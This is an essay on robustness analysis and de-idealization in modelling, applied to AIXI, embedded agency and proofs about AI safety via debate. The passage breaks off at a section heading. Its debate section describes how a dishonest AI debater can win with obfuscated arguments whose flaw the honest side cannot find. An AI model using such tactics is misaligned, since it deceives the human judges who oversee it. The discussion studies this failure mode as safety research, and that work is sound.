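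A representational test is impressive only if the new model could have failed it. In one of Weisberg and Reisman's simulations, at least one species died out whatever the settings. They did not count this against the Volterra principle. Instead, they looked for a simulation in which both species survive, and got one by limiting the number of prey. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen (2012) argue that the principle served as a design requirement for the simulation, so the simulation's agreement with the principle could not also be evidence for it.

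Weisberg and Reisman had a reasonable excuse for discarding models. Ecologists already had good empirical evidence for the Volterra principle, and a model in which no predators survive cannot show how a pesticide affects them. An alignment theorist who discarded every model that didn't produce her theorem would not have that excuse, because there is no field evidence about machines that don't exist.

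### Does agreement among false models prove anything?

Levins's phrase suggests that a modeller can get truth out of falsehoods by collecting enough of them. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this would be confirmation without data. If several models all imply a result R, and the modeller knows that at least one of them is true, then R must be true. But if she knows that they are all false, or doesn't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for R. For example, "whales are sharks" and "whales are trout" both imply that whales have gills, which they don't. Robustness analysis therefore seems to fail when all the models are idealized, which is when modellers turn to it.

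Levins replied in the same year that he had never meant to do without observation. Biologists use observation to choose the assumption that all the models share, and again to test the predictions. The search for robust theorems was a way of finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing".

Weisberg accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models, but thinks they overlook what a robust theorem is. It is the claim that a certain structure produces R if nothing interferes, not the claim that R is true, so it can be true even if every model in the set contains falsehoods. The modeller's confidence in it comes from what Weisberg calls low-level confirmation, which is past experience that a type of mathematics can represent a type of phenomenon. Ecologists have learnt, for instance, that differential equations describe growing populations well. On this account,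 modellers discover the theorem through robustness analysis but don't confirm it that way. To predict from the theorem what will happen in a real lake, they must also show that the structure exists there and that no other cause overrides it.

This answers the charge of confirmation without data, but it gives robustness analysis a smaller role than Levins's phrase suggested. Houkes and Vaesen ask what past experience has confirmed. If it has confirmed only that differential equations are useful in ecology, that is too general to support a claim about predators. If it has confirmed that the Lotka–Volterra equations describe predators and prey, the modeller knew this before she started, and comparing versions of the equations cannot make the whole family more credible.

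Houkes and Vaesen illustrate this with research on how new technologies replace old ones, as ballpoint pens replaced fountain pens. Some researchers model this as competition between species, using Lotka–Volterra-type equations. In one such study, Saviotti and Mani found that when many new technologies arrive and compete strongly, others disappear at least as fast as new ones come in, across a range of growth rates. In other models, technologies spread by word of mouth or disappear because they become obsolete. If these processes drive real markets, it doesn't matter much how many competition models agree. For the same reason, a theorem that holds for every variety of expected-utility maximizer is informative about future AI systems only if they will resemble expected-utility maximizers. Houkes and Vaesen allow that, within a family of models that is already credible, agreement among diverse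 members can give some extra reason to believe a prediction.

Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, tries to work out where that extra reason comes from. Suppose Volterra's contemporaries derive the principle R from a core assumption C and three auxiliary assumptions, one of which, A₁, is that prey cannot hide. At first they don't know which of the four R depends on. Then somebody derives R from a model in which prey can hide. This shows that R doesn't depend on A₁, so the modellers should become more confident that it depends on the remaining assumptions, including C.

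Lehtinen states this as two rules. A modeller should become more confident that R needs X when she derives R from a new combination of assumptions that includes X, and less confident when she derives R without X. These rules only have an effect if someone seriously suspected that one of the eliminated assumptions produced the result. For example, a modeller learns nothing by assuming that the moon is made of green cheese and then showing that R follows without that assumption. Each further success also tends to change her confidence less than the one before.

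McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that nobody can learn anything in this way. If R follows from a set of assumptions, the fact that it follows is a logical truth, and on the standard theory of probability a rational person is already certain of every logical truth. Lehtinen replies that real modellers lack this certainty and do find things out by proving them. This seems right. MIRI's researchers study the same gap in the standard theory under the name of logical uncertainty.

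A more serious limit is that the rules raise confidence in every assumption the models still share, including the false ones. Only further tests can separate the false assumptions from C. The core, C, may also be too loosely stated. Lehtinen takes it to be the condition that predators slow the growth of prey while prey speed up the growth of predators. The predators that fight over territory satisfy this condition, yet the pesticide reduces their prey.

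Lehtinen also agrees with Orzack and Sober that a derivation adds no direct evidence for R. It can only strengthen the link between C and R, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Climate models, for example, share the assumption that carbon dioxide traps heat, and from it they derive both recent warming, which scientists have measured, and future warming, which scientists can't measure yet. If robustness analysis shows that both results depend on the shared assumption rather than on, say, a particular treatment of clouds, the measurements of past warming also support the forecast. This requires both results to be robust, and even then the support is a matter of degree, because the models may all share some error.

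As with the forecast, robustness analysis can connect a theorem about unbuilt machines to evidence only if the same core also predicts something researchers can observe in existing systems. Otherwise, it can show only that the theorem's conclusion follows from fewer assumptions than people thought, which is worth knowing but isn't evidence about the machines.

### What modellers learn when a result fails

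A failed robustness test can be more informative than a passed one, because a result that survives a change may still depend on something the modeller has not changed. If the result disappears when she changes exactly one assumption, she knows that this assumption matters and which feature of the real system she most needs to investigate.

Levins gave an early example. Ecologists could use the standard equation for a growing population, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, to derive that species that breed faster have smaller average populations. Egbert Leigh derived the same conclusion from a model of many predator and prey species. Levins noticed that the two models were less different than they looked. In both, a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended when they defined r as a growth rate. He added that one small change, a term −px for deaths from outside predators,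 could reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 100 and p = 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 50, and one with r = 0.5 settles at 80, so the faster breeder has the larger population. Levins called the theorem "fragile" and said that biologists could not assert it as a fact. They had learnt that it depends on how a population declines, which they could observe.

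Houkes and colleagues describe a similar case from the study of scientific communities. Kevin Zollman built a model in which scientists who share less information are more likely to settle on the better of two theories, because they don't all abandon it after a few unlucky experiments. Several other models gave the same result. Then AnneMarie Borg and colleagues modelled scientists as people who exchange arguments, and the effect did not appear. They identified the assumptions responsible, which helped specify the kind of research Zollman's conclusion applies to.

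A failed robustness test is informative only if the new model is reasonable. As Houkes and Vaesen remark, someone could model predators and prey as a set of connected springs, but nobody would give up the Volterra principle because it failed to hold in that model. Changing one assumption at a time also helps, because if a modeller replaces the whole framework and the result disappears, she still has to find out which difference was responsible.

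### Choosing the test

A modeller who reports that her result is robust therefore needs to have varied the assumptions that matter for her purpose.

A Galilean idealizer defends a distortion by saying that she will remove it when she can, so she has to remove it or show how much difference it makes. Agreement among models that all keep the distortion does neither. For example, ten theorems about agents with unlimited computing power, however varied, do not establish how an agent with limited computing power behaves.

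She may be able to bound the effect of a distortion without removing it. Levins pointed out that the founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments change. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will lie between the effects of constant selection at those two strengths. The founders could therefore answer their question with two easy calculations, without the impossible task of calculating the effect of varying selection. This works only if the effect of the varying factor stays between the effects at its two extremes, which a modeller has to argue for in each case.

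A minimalist idealizer must show more, because she claims to have found the factors that matter. The result should disappear when she removes the core factor from the model, since otherwise that factor may be irrelevant to it. The result should still hold when she changes the other assumptions, especially those that critics doubt. The core factor must also be present in the target, which she cannot establish with a theorem.

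People tend to forget the last requirement when the mathematics is impressive. In Schelling's model, mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, and they make the difference there. But Lehtinen notes that institutionalized racism in city planning could also have produced segregation by itself. Explaining why a particular city is segregated therefore requires studying that city.

For a multiple-models idealizer, the right test depends on why she keeps several models. If she relies on their agreement, the models need to be independent, meaning that they don't share a doubtful assumption that could be producing the result. The number of models is a poor guide to this, since a dozen variants of one model may share all their important assumptions.

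If a theorist keeps several models because each serves a different purpose, the models don't have to agree at all. Nuclear physicists use the shell model, in which protons and neutrons occupy separate energy levels, and the liquid-drop model, which treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid. Houkes and Vaesen point out that physicists already trust each model for its own purposes, so finding that the two agree would add little. A reader should ask for a clear statement of which model is used for which question, and evidence that each is good for its purpose.

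| Purpose | What the modeller has to show | What does not count | What a failure means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galilean | She has removed the distortion, or has bounded its effect on the result | Agreement among models that all keep the distortion | The original result was an artefact, or needs a correction |
| Minimalist | The result vanishes without the core factor, it survives changes to the other assumptions, and the factor is present in the target | Varying only the numbers, when critics doubt the structure | She has left out a factor that matters, kept one that doesn't, or described a different system |
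| Multiple models that support a shared conclusion | The models do not share a doubtful assumption that could produce the conclusion | The number of models | The agreement may come from the shared assumption |
| Multiple models with different jobs | Each model has a stated job and does it well | Agreement between the models | At least one job needs a better model |

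## Checking a promise to remove distortions in AIXI and embedded agency research

Research on ideal agents is a good place to check whether Galilean idealizers keep their promise to remove distortions. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, has an exact definition, and its distortions are easy to list. Researchers have been working on these distortions since the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. Some of these researchers follow Hutter, others worked at MIRI, and the two groups have borrowed from each other.

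### Why start with unlimited computing power?

MIRI's researchers often study agents that would need more computing power than any real machine could have. They call this unbounded analysis and defend it with a story about chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position does not determine the next move.

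Poe had missed that a machine can follow every line of legal moves to the end of the game and then pick the move that leads to the best result it can force, as Claude Shannon showed in 1950. A game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the number of possible games is finite. Shannon put it at about 10^120, and a machine that checked a million games a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. By the time Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, programmers had found several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches of the search that cannot change the choice.

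Defenders of unbounded analysis conclude that Shannon was no longer confused about chess, even though strong chess programs were still decades away. They also argue that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less.

Any problem that can be solved with limited computing power can also be solved with unlimited computing power, because a program that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one. It doesn't follow that theorists should look for the unbounded solution first. Engineers trained neural networks to recognise faces without first writing down a procedure that would do it on an infinitely fast computer. An unbounded solution can also be a poor guide to a practical one. For example, one can sort a list by trying every possible order until one is right, but for 20 items this means trying up to 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A standard sorting method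 works nothing like this and needs fewer than a hundred comparisons.

Critics of the chess analogy object more specifically that Shannon's exhaustive search needs a very large but finite amount of computing, while Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, needs an infinite amount. Solomonoff induction has to consider every program that might reproduce the data seen so far, and no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run forever without one. Shannon also described a method that needs far less computing. It looks a few moves ahead and estimates who is winning, and people could have built a machine to run it.

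Defenders can point to a finite version, in which a computer at stage N runs every program of up to N bits for up to N steps. Its predictions approach Solomonoff's as N grows. But nobody can calculate in general how far apart the two are at a given stage, because a method for doing so would make Solomonoff induction computable. Solomonoff therefore improved on having no idea how to automate induction, but this was a smaller advance than Shannon's.

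The defenders also list ways in which unbounded analysis goes wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes are easier to miss. A theorist can also simplify away the thing that confused her, and a suspiciously easy paper is a warning sign that she may have done so. Suppose she wants to know how an agent could safely build a successor that shares its goals. If she lets the agent simulate the successor exactly, the problem disappears, but only because she has made the agent bigger than anything it builds. The remedy is to turn that objection into a new requirement, in this case that a solution must allow the successor to be at least as capable as its builder.

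Another mistake is to hide the confusion in a residual term. A theorist might define an agent that calculates the value of its actions' effects on the outside world "plus R", where R is the value of their effects on the agent's own hardware. If she cannot say how to compute R, she no longer has an unbounded solution.

### AIXI, term by term

AIXI interacts with a world in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the parts of its definition. Put together for a world that lasts m steps, they yield this rule:

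aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (rₜ + … + r_m) Σ_{p : U(p, a₁…a_m) = e₁…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(p))

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each p is a program that represents a complete hypothesis about how the world works, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition under the last Σ keeps only programs that produce exactly the percepts e₁ to e_m when they receive the actions a₁ to a_m. This excludes any program that contradicts something AIXI has already seen.

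ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. These weights form the Solomonoff prior. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) links them to Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations) and to a principle of Epicurus, usually read as advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

The bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ over percepts averages over what the world might do next, and each max encodes the assumption that AIXI will make the best choice on its next turn. Finally, argmax picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

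Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's experience so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program gets four times the weight of the longer one, so its probability is 80 per cent. It predicts 10 points for going left and none for going right, while the longer program predicts none for left and 30 for right. Left is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average and right is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program predicted 50 points for going right, right would be worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 and AIXI would go right, even though it would still give that program a probability of only 20 per cent.

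The definition contains at least five distortions.

| What AIXI's definition assumes | How a real machine differs |
| --- | --- |
| Unlimited computing power | Thinking takes time and memory |
| A sealed boundary, which only actions and percepts cross | The machine's hardware is part of the world |
| A true hypothesis among the programs it considers | The world may contain things that no hypothesis on the machine's list describes |
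| No self-modification | People, accidents or the machine itself can change how it chooses |
| A given reward | Somebody has to decide what to reward and how to measure it |

### Limiting the computing power

Hutter himself proposed a finite version, AIXI-tl. It considers only policies that fit into l bits and run for at most t steps of computation per decision. Each policy outputs an estimate of its future reward, and AIXI-tl admits only policies with a proof that this estimate is never too high. At every step it runs all the admitted policies and follows the one with the highest estimate. AIXI-tl is at least as good as any policy within the same limits that has such a proof.

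AIXI-tl needs roughly t × 2^l steps of computation for each decision, which is infeasible even for small l. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, programs of exactly 100 bits, and 100 bits hold only about twelve letters of ordinary text. A computer that tested 10^18 programs a second would take some 40,000 years to test them all, and it would have to do this for every decision. That rate is generous, since the largest supercomputers perform around 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and testing a program takes more than one operation. Testing all programs of 110 bits would take 41 million years. Faster hardware doesn't help much, because doubling the speed only lets the computer handle programs one bit longer in the same time.

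Planning requires additional computation. An agent with two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step faces 4^50 possible futures when it looks 50 steps ahead, which is again 2^100. AIXI-tl is computable but far from tractable.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built an approximation of AIXI that runs. Instead of all programs, it considers only models in which the next percept depends on a limited number of recent bits. Each model corresponds to a tree that branches on the latest bit, then the one before it, and so on. Even with a depth of at most five, there are 458,330 possible trees. A method called context tree weighting averages over all of them while updating only about six nodes per bit. For planning, the program samples possible futures instead of examining every one. It learnt to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and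 a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, though it played Pac-Man well below the best possible level.

This did remove the distortion, but it also removed what makes AIXI appealing, the ability to learn any computable pattern. An agent that remembers 50 bits cannot learn that a light flashes once every thousand steps if nothing else changes in between. A longer memory would solve that case but would not restore AIXI's full range of programs.

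Another approach is to study the limits directly, as MIRI's researchers did with logical induction, a computable procedure for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true, and imagine traders who look for mispriced bets. Suppose the procedure kept pricing claims of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 0.5. About one in ten is true, so a trader could get rich by betting against them. The procedure adjusts its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Its prices for these claims therefore settle near 0.1 long before anyone could calculate the digits.

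Logical induction addresses a limitation that AIXI's definition leaves out. But the procedure is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful estimate of when.

More recently, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines agents with a limited budget of work. Reading an observation, choosing what to compute, storing the result and updating beliefs all count as work. AIXI's ideal policy does not account for any of this. The approach draws on an older literature on bounded optimality, which defines the best agent as the best program for a particular machine. This definition is closer to what an engineer needs, but it gives up AIXI's single answer for every machine.

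### Bad priors and missing hypotheses

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal computer U, because a program that is short on one may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction in the long run, since the predictor will see enough data to correct a poor prior. An agent may not see enough data, because its actions determine what it observes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of prior can lock AIXI into any computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. They constructed universal computers whose priors give great weight to the hypothesis that departing from the policy ends all reward. Suppose the policy is to sit still, which has an expected total reward of 0.1, and no policy can earn more than 1. If the prior assigns 99 per cent probability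 to that hypothesis, trying anything else is worth at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. AIXI therefore sits still and never sees the evidence that would refute the hypothesis. Calling AIXI optimal is a weaker claim than it sounds, because AIXI is optimal only relative to its own prior.

One repair is to make the agent experiment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that acts at random a small fraction of the time. It predicts the total reward that would follow each action, without modelling the world, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, which is closer to how most practical reinforcement learning works. They prove that, with suitable settings, its performance eventually comes as close to the best possible as one likes. AIXI does not have this property, and neither does any other agent that never randomises. But the sealed boundary hides a risk of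 this repair, since a real machine that keeps trying things at random may eventually break itself.

Their proof also requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true one, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. AIXI meets this condition if its world is computable, but not if the world contains another AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI itself is not.

Adding the missing hypothesis by hand does not work either. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each works out its best response. If agent 1's best response isn't on agent 2's list, one can add it. But this changes agent 2's beliefs, so its best response may change to one that isn't on agent 1's list, and the process can repeat without end.

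Reflective oracles, which MIRI's researchers introduced in 2015, stop this regress. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Such a program could ask whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. With such an oracle, an agent can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself.

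The oracle is an imaginary device, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a program can compute a suitable one in the limit. This means that the program keeps improving its answers and eventually gets them right, so one can stop it at any time and use its current guess. Their oracle handled only two symbols, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to larger alphabets. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI. They also call it a serious limitation that an agent built on such an oracle still has unlimited computing power.

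### Putting the agent inside the world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running her brain. A real machine is more like a character in the game, because it is an embedded agent, which means it is part of the environment it reasons about and smaller than that environment. If AIXI controlled a robot, it could not represent the fact that dropping an anvil on its processor would end its thinking.

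Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out the problems this raises. An embedded agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. It has to evaluate actions it will not take, although its own decision process is one of the facts about the world. It may have to trust a more capable successor, and its own parts may end up working against it. Demski and Garrabrant mainly organise these problems and do not offer a replacement for AIXI. They grant that reflective oracles let a theorist treat agents like any other part of the environment, but find that models built on them have several major limitations.

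The most direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as it predicts percepts. Many researchers had assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter checked this using a very simple world that repeats the agent's last action back to it as a percept. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the modified agent never reliably learns this rule. In deterministic worlds, rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities add up to one fixes the problem. The negative result is also limited because the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

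At the other extreme, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary completely in 2012. In their most radical model, an agent is just a string of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, since it assumes too little.

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, went further than the direct repair. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent therefore learns about itself by watching what it does, and what it learns can be evidence about others. The researchers prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. If an agent has a grain of truth, its predictions converge on what happens.

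Removing the boundary changes some of the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. An agent outside the world treats the other player's choice as fixed, and defecting earns more against either choice, so it defects even against an exact copy of itself. An embedded agent may take its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it thinks the other will match its choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

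If a theorist had used AIXI to predict that advanced AI systems will defect against their own copies, her conclusion would have come from AIXI's assumption that an agent is separate from its environment. But the result for embedded agents assumes that an agent should count a choice as good merely because it would be good news about somebody else, which many decision theorists deny.

### Self-modification and reward

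AIXI never changes its rule for choosing actions, and nothing in the world can overwrite that rule. MIRI's work on tiling agents addresses this distortion. A tiling agent would approve of building a successor with the same goals and the same kind of reasoning. That successor could then approve of another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

Suppose an agent builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good, and the successor acts only on what it can prove. The agent must then prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system of arithmetic that can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" can already prove S. The agent therefore cannot prove in general that a successor using the same proof system is reliable. It can trust a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation must use a weaker system than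 the one before.

Logical inductors avoid part of this problem because they work with probabilities and come to trust their own future estimates. But they do not yet give us an agent that can safely rebuild itself. Research continues, and GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations* index lists a post on a small tiling result from May 2025.

Researchers cannot learn much about self-improvement from AIXI until they remove its unlimited computing power. Greater speed would not help a machine that already computes everything instantly. Wyeth and Hutter likewise find it unclear how an agent with a reflective oracle would treat recursive self-improvement, and they attribute this to the agent's unlimited computing power.

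Researchers have done less about the given reward. AIXI maximises a number that arrives with its percepts, whether or not that number measures what people intended. For alignment this is the most serious of the five distortions, because choosing and measuring the right goal is a large part of the problem. Theorists have replaced the reward with more general utility functions, which assign a value to an entire history, but somebody still has to write the function. MIRI's researchers nonetheless see AIXI as a milestone in alignment theory because it was the first completely specified agent of this kind, which let them identify exactly where in its definition its goal may differ from its designers'.

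### When a distortion cannot be removed smoothly

These researchers might need more time, or some of the distortions might be impossible to remove bit by bit. Philosophers of physics call an idealization controllable if modellers can use theory to work out how to compensate for it, and uncontrollable if they can't. Uncontrollable idealizations typically involve a limit at which behaviour changes abruptly.

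Wayne's *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* uses the example of Galileo's ideal pendulum, which swings forever. If air resistance were proportional to speed, physicists could correct the model exactly. But real air resistance also has a part that grows with the square of the speed, which makes the equation much harder to solve. After t swings, the amplitude has shrunk from A to roughly A/(1 + kt), where k measures the resistance. If k is 0.001 per swing, the ideal model is off by about one per cent after 10 swings and by a factor of two after 1,000. Making k ten times smaller only delays the error, because the pendulum eventually all but stops unless k is exactly zero.

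Physicists can still calculate the motion very accurately, but Wayne objects that their method needs an extra assumption about the form of the answer, which comes from observing pendulums. He concludes that Galileo's pendulum is not a Galilean idealization and that such models can still explain things. That conclusion doesn't help someone who has promised to remove the distortion.

Nobody has shown whether AIXI's unlimited computing power behaves like k. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because once thinking uses any time or resources, an agent has to decide what to think about, which AIXI never has to do. The difference may be negligible for a single decision, but over a long life, an agent that can choose what to learn, store or build for later use might end up behaving quite differently from AIXI.

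The distortions also depend on one another. Making an agent finite makes it computable, but that alone does not fit it inside its own hypotheses. An agent that tests every possible world for up to t steps takes more than t steps to do so, which means it cannot test a world that contains itself. Raising t doesn't help because the agent's running time rises too. Knuuttila and Morgan warned of such dependence when they doubted that modellers can reverse their simplifications one at a time.

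### Three ways to keep the promise

On a strict view, then, researchers seem unlikely to keep the promise. But Luo and Chua prefer a looser account, on which a modeller de-idealizes by showing that her model is close enough, for her purposes, to something more realistic, which may itself contain idealizations. They describe three ways of doing this.

In intra-model de-idealization, the modeller varies a parameter within one family of models. The van der Waals equation, for instance, has one constant for the attraction between molecules and another for their volume. As both constants approach zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law, and physicists can work out at which pressures and temperatures the simpler law is accurate. AIXI-tl has the right form for this because one can raise its limits, t and l. But nobody has a usable estimate of how much worse an agent with realistic limits on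 computation will do than AIXI, or of the situations in which the two will behave alike.

In inter-model de-idealization, the modeller shows that a feature of her model reappears in more realistic models of a different kind, which needn't share a parameter with hers. For example, the first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities at their centres. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then derived singularities without it. Their theorems needed a new assumption, that light can become trapped in a certain way, and other physicists later showed that this happens under quite general conditions.

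Research on ideal agents has made the most progress in removing its distortions. Bayesian learning leads to accurate predictions in AIXI, in agents with reflective oracles and in the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues, as long as the true hypothesis is available. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't depend on the sealed boundary between agent and environment, but defection against a copy does, since it disappears when the boundary is removed. Almost all the models that support these findings still assume unlimited computing power.

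In measurement de-idealization, a modeller compares predictions with measurements, studies the pattern of the errors and checks whether improving the model shrinks them. For example, Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut closed most of the gap by carrying the calculation one stage further. Research on ideal agents has hardly begun to do this. Veness and colleagues tested a program on small games, and Kim and Lee also report experiments with a computable version of their agent. These tests show that the programs can learn, but they don't measure how far real AI systems depart from AIXI or whether a better theory reduces the gap.

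Defenders of AIXI have a reply to this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes training large language models as a bounded approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, because the models learn to predict, and so in effect to compress, a vast range of text, and improve with scale. Adding planning would then supply the rest of AIXI. The paper also holds that Meulemans and colleagues have addressed the problems of embeddedness and of other agents.

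The comparison with language models is promising, but so far it is an interpretation. Almost any theory of learning implies that more data and computing improve prediction. To test this theory, researchers would have to use it to predict how large the remaining errors should be, or which patterns a network of a given size should miss, and then check those predictions. On embeddedness, the new framework addresses the logical problem of agents that reason about themselves, but it doesn't yet describe an agent that has to do so on a real computer.

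A more modest defence is that AIXI was never supposed to resemble a real machine. Arbital's *AIXI* compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, an unrealistic case that students need to understand before they can handle harder ones. Demski and Garrabrant likewise accept that AIXI helps explain the part of realistic agency that consists of roughly Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. This defence fits the deconfusion argument for MIRI's agenda, and the record supports it. Without an exact definition of an agent outside the world, researchers could hardly have worked out so precisely what goes wrong when the agent is inside it.

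The history of the Ising model, a highly simplified picture of a magnet from 1920, also offers AIXI's defenders some encouragement. Luo and Chua recount that most physicists dismissed the model as irrelevant to real materials. In the 1960s, physicists compared it with new measurements of how fluids behave near the point at which liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Experiments gave a value of about 4.2 for one important number. Older theories predicted 3 and the Ising model about 5.2, which was only slightly closer, but later refinements and experiments narrowed the gap. AIXI might have a similar future. But physicists came to accept the Ising model because it yielded numbers they could compare with experiments, and AIXI's defenders have yet to derive such numbers for the systems people build.

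## Checking the same promise in proofs about AI debate

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot check on their own. Like AIXI, it began with a proof about ideal agents, and theorists have been revising the proof's assumptions ever since.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question in short statements, and that a human judge then decide which one said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, and both systems learn by debating each other many times, as programs have learnt to play Go. After training, people can use the answers without running the debates.

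Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if both sides always choose their best reply, that line is evidence about all the others. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

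### One leaf in a million

They supported this claim with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. In their proof, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can decide any question in PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer when its memory use is limited in the same way, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. A judge that hears only one system can decide only NP questions, for which every correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check.

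For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below 2^20 (1,048,576), when there are actually 82,025. She must say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they reach a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime and finds that Alice's claim about it is false. The possible choices form a binary tree of depth 20 with about a million leaves, but the judge has only had to check 20 sums and one leaf.

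The proof depends on four assumptions that real debates do not meet:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.
- Both sides play optimally.
- The judge never makes a mistake about a small step.
- The question splits into parts that the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues called the comparison with PSPACE an analogy. Their list of future work starts with richer theoretical models, because theirs has error-free judges and debaters with unlimited computing power. They also wrote that no practical system will play optimally. They wanted to remove these distortions, so the idealization is Galilean.

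### Flaws that nobody can find

Unlimited computing power turned out to be a difference-maker. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems with people as debaters and judges. They dealt with several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, a debater who suspected her opponent of shifting his meaning could cross-examine a copy of him that did not know how the debate had continued. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

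Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she would have to be able to factor the number to know reliably which one to attack.

If Bob can't tell which branch contains the flaw, he has to guess. In a binary tree of depth 20 with one false leaf, he finds it about once in a million debates. The judge sees a correct step almost every time, just as she would if the argument were honest.

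Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all their physics questions, and they found no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power, which is far less than PSPACE.

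### Writing the whole argument out

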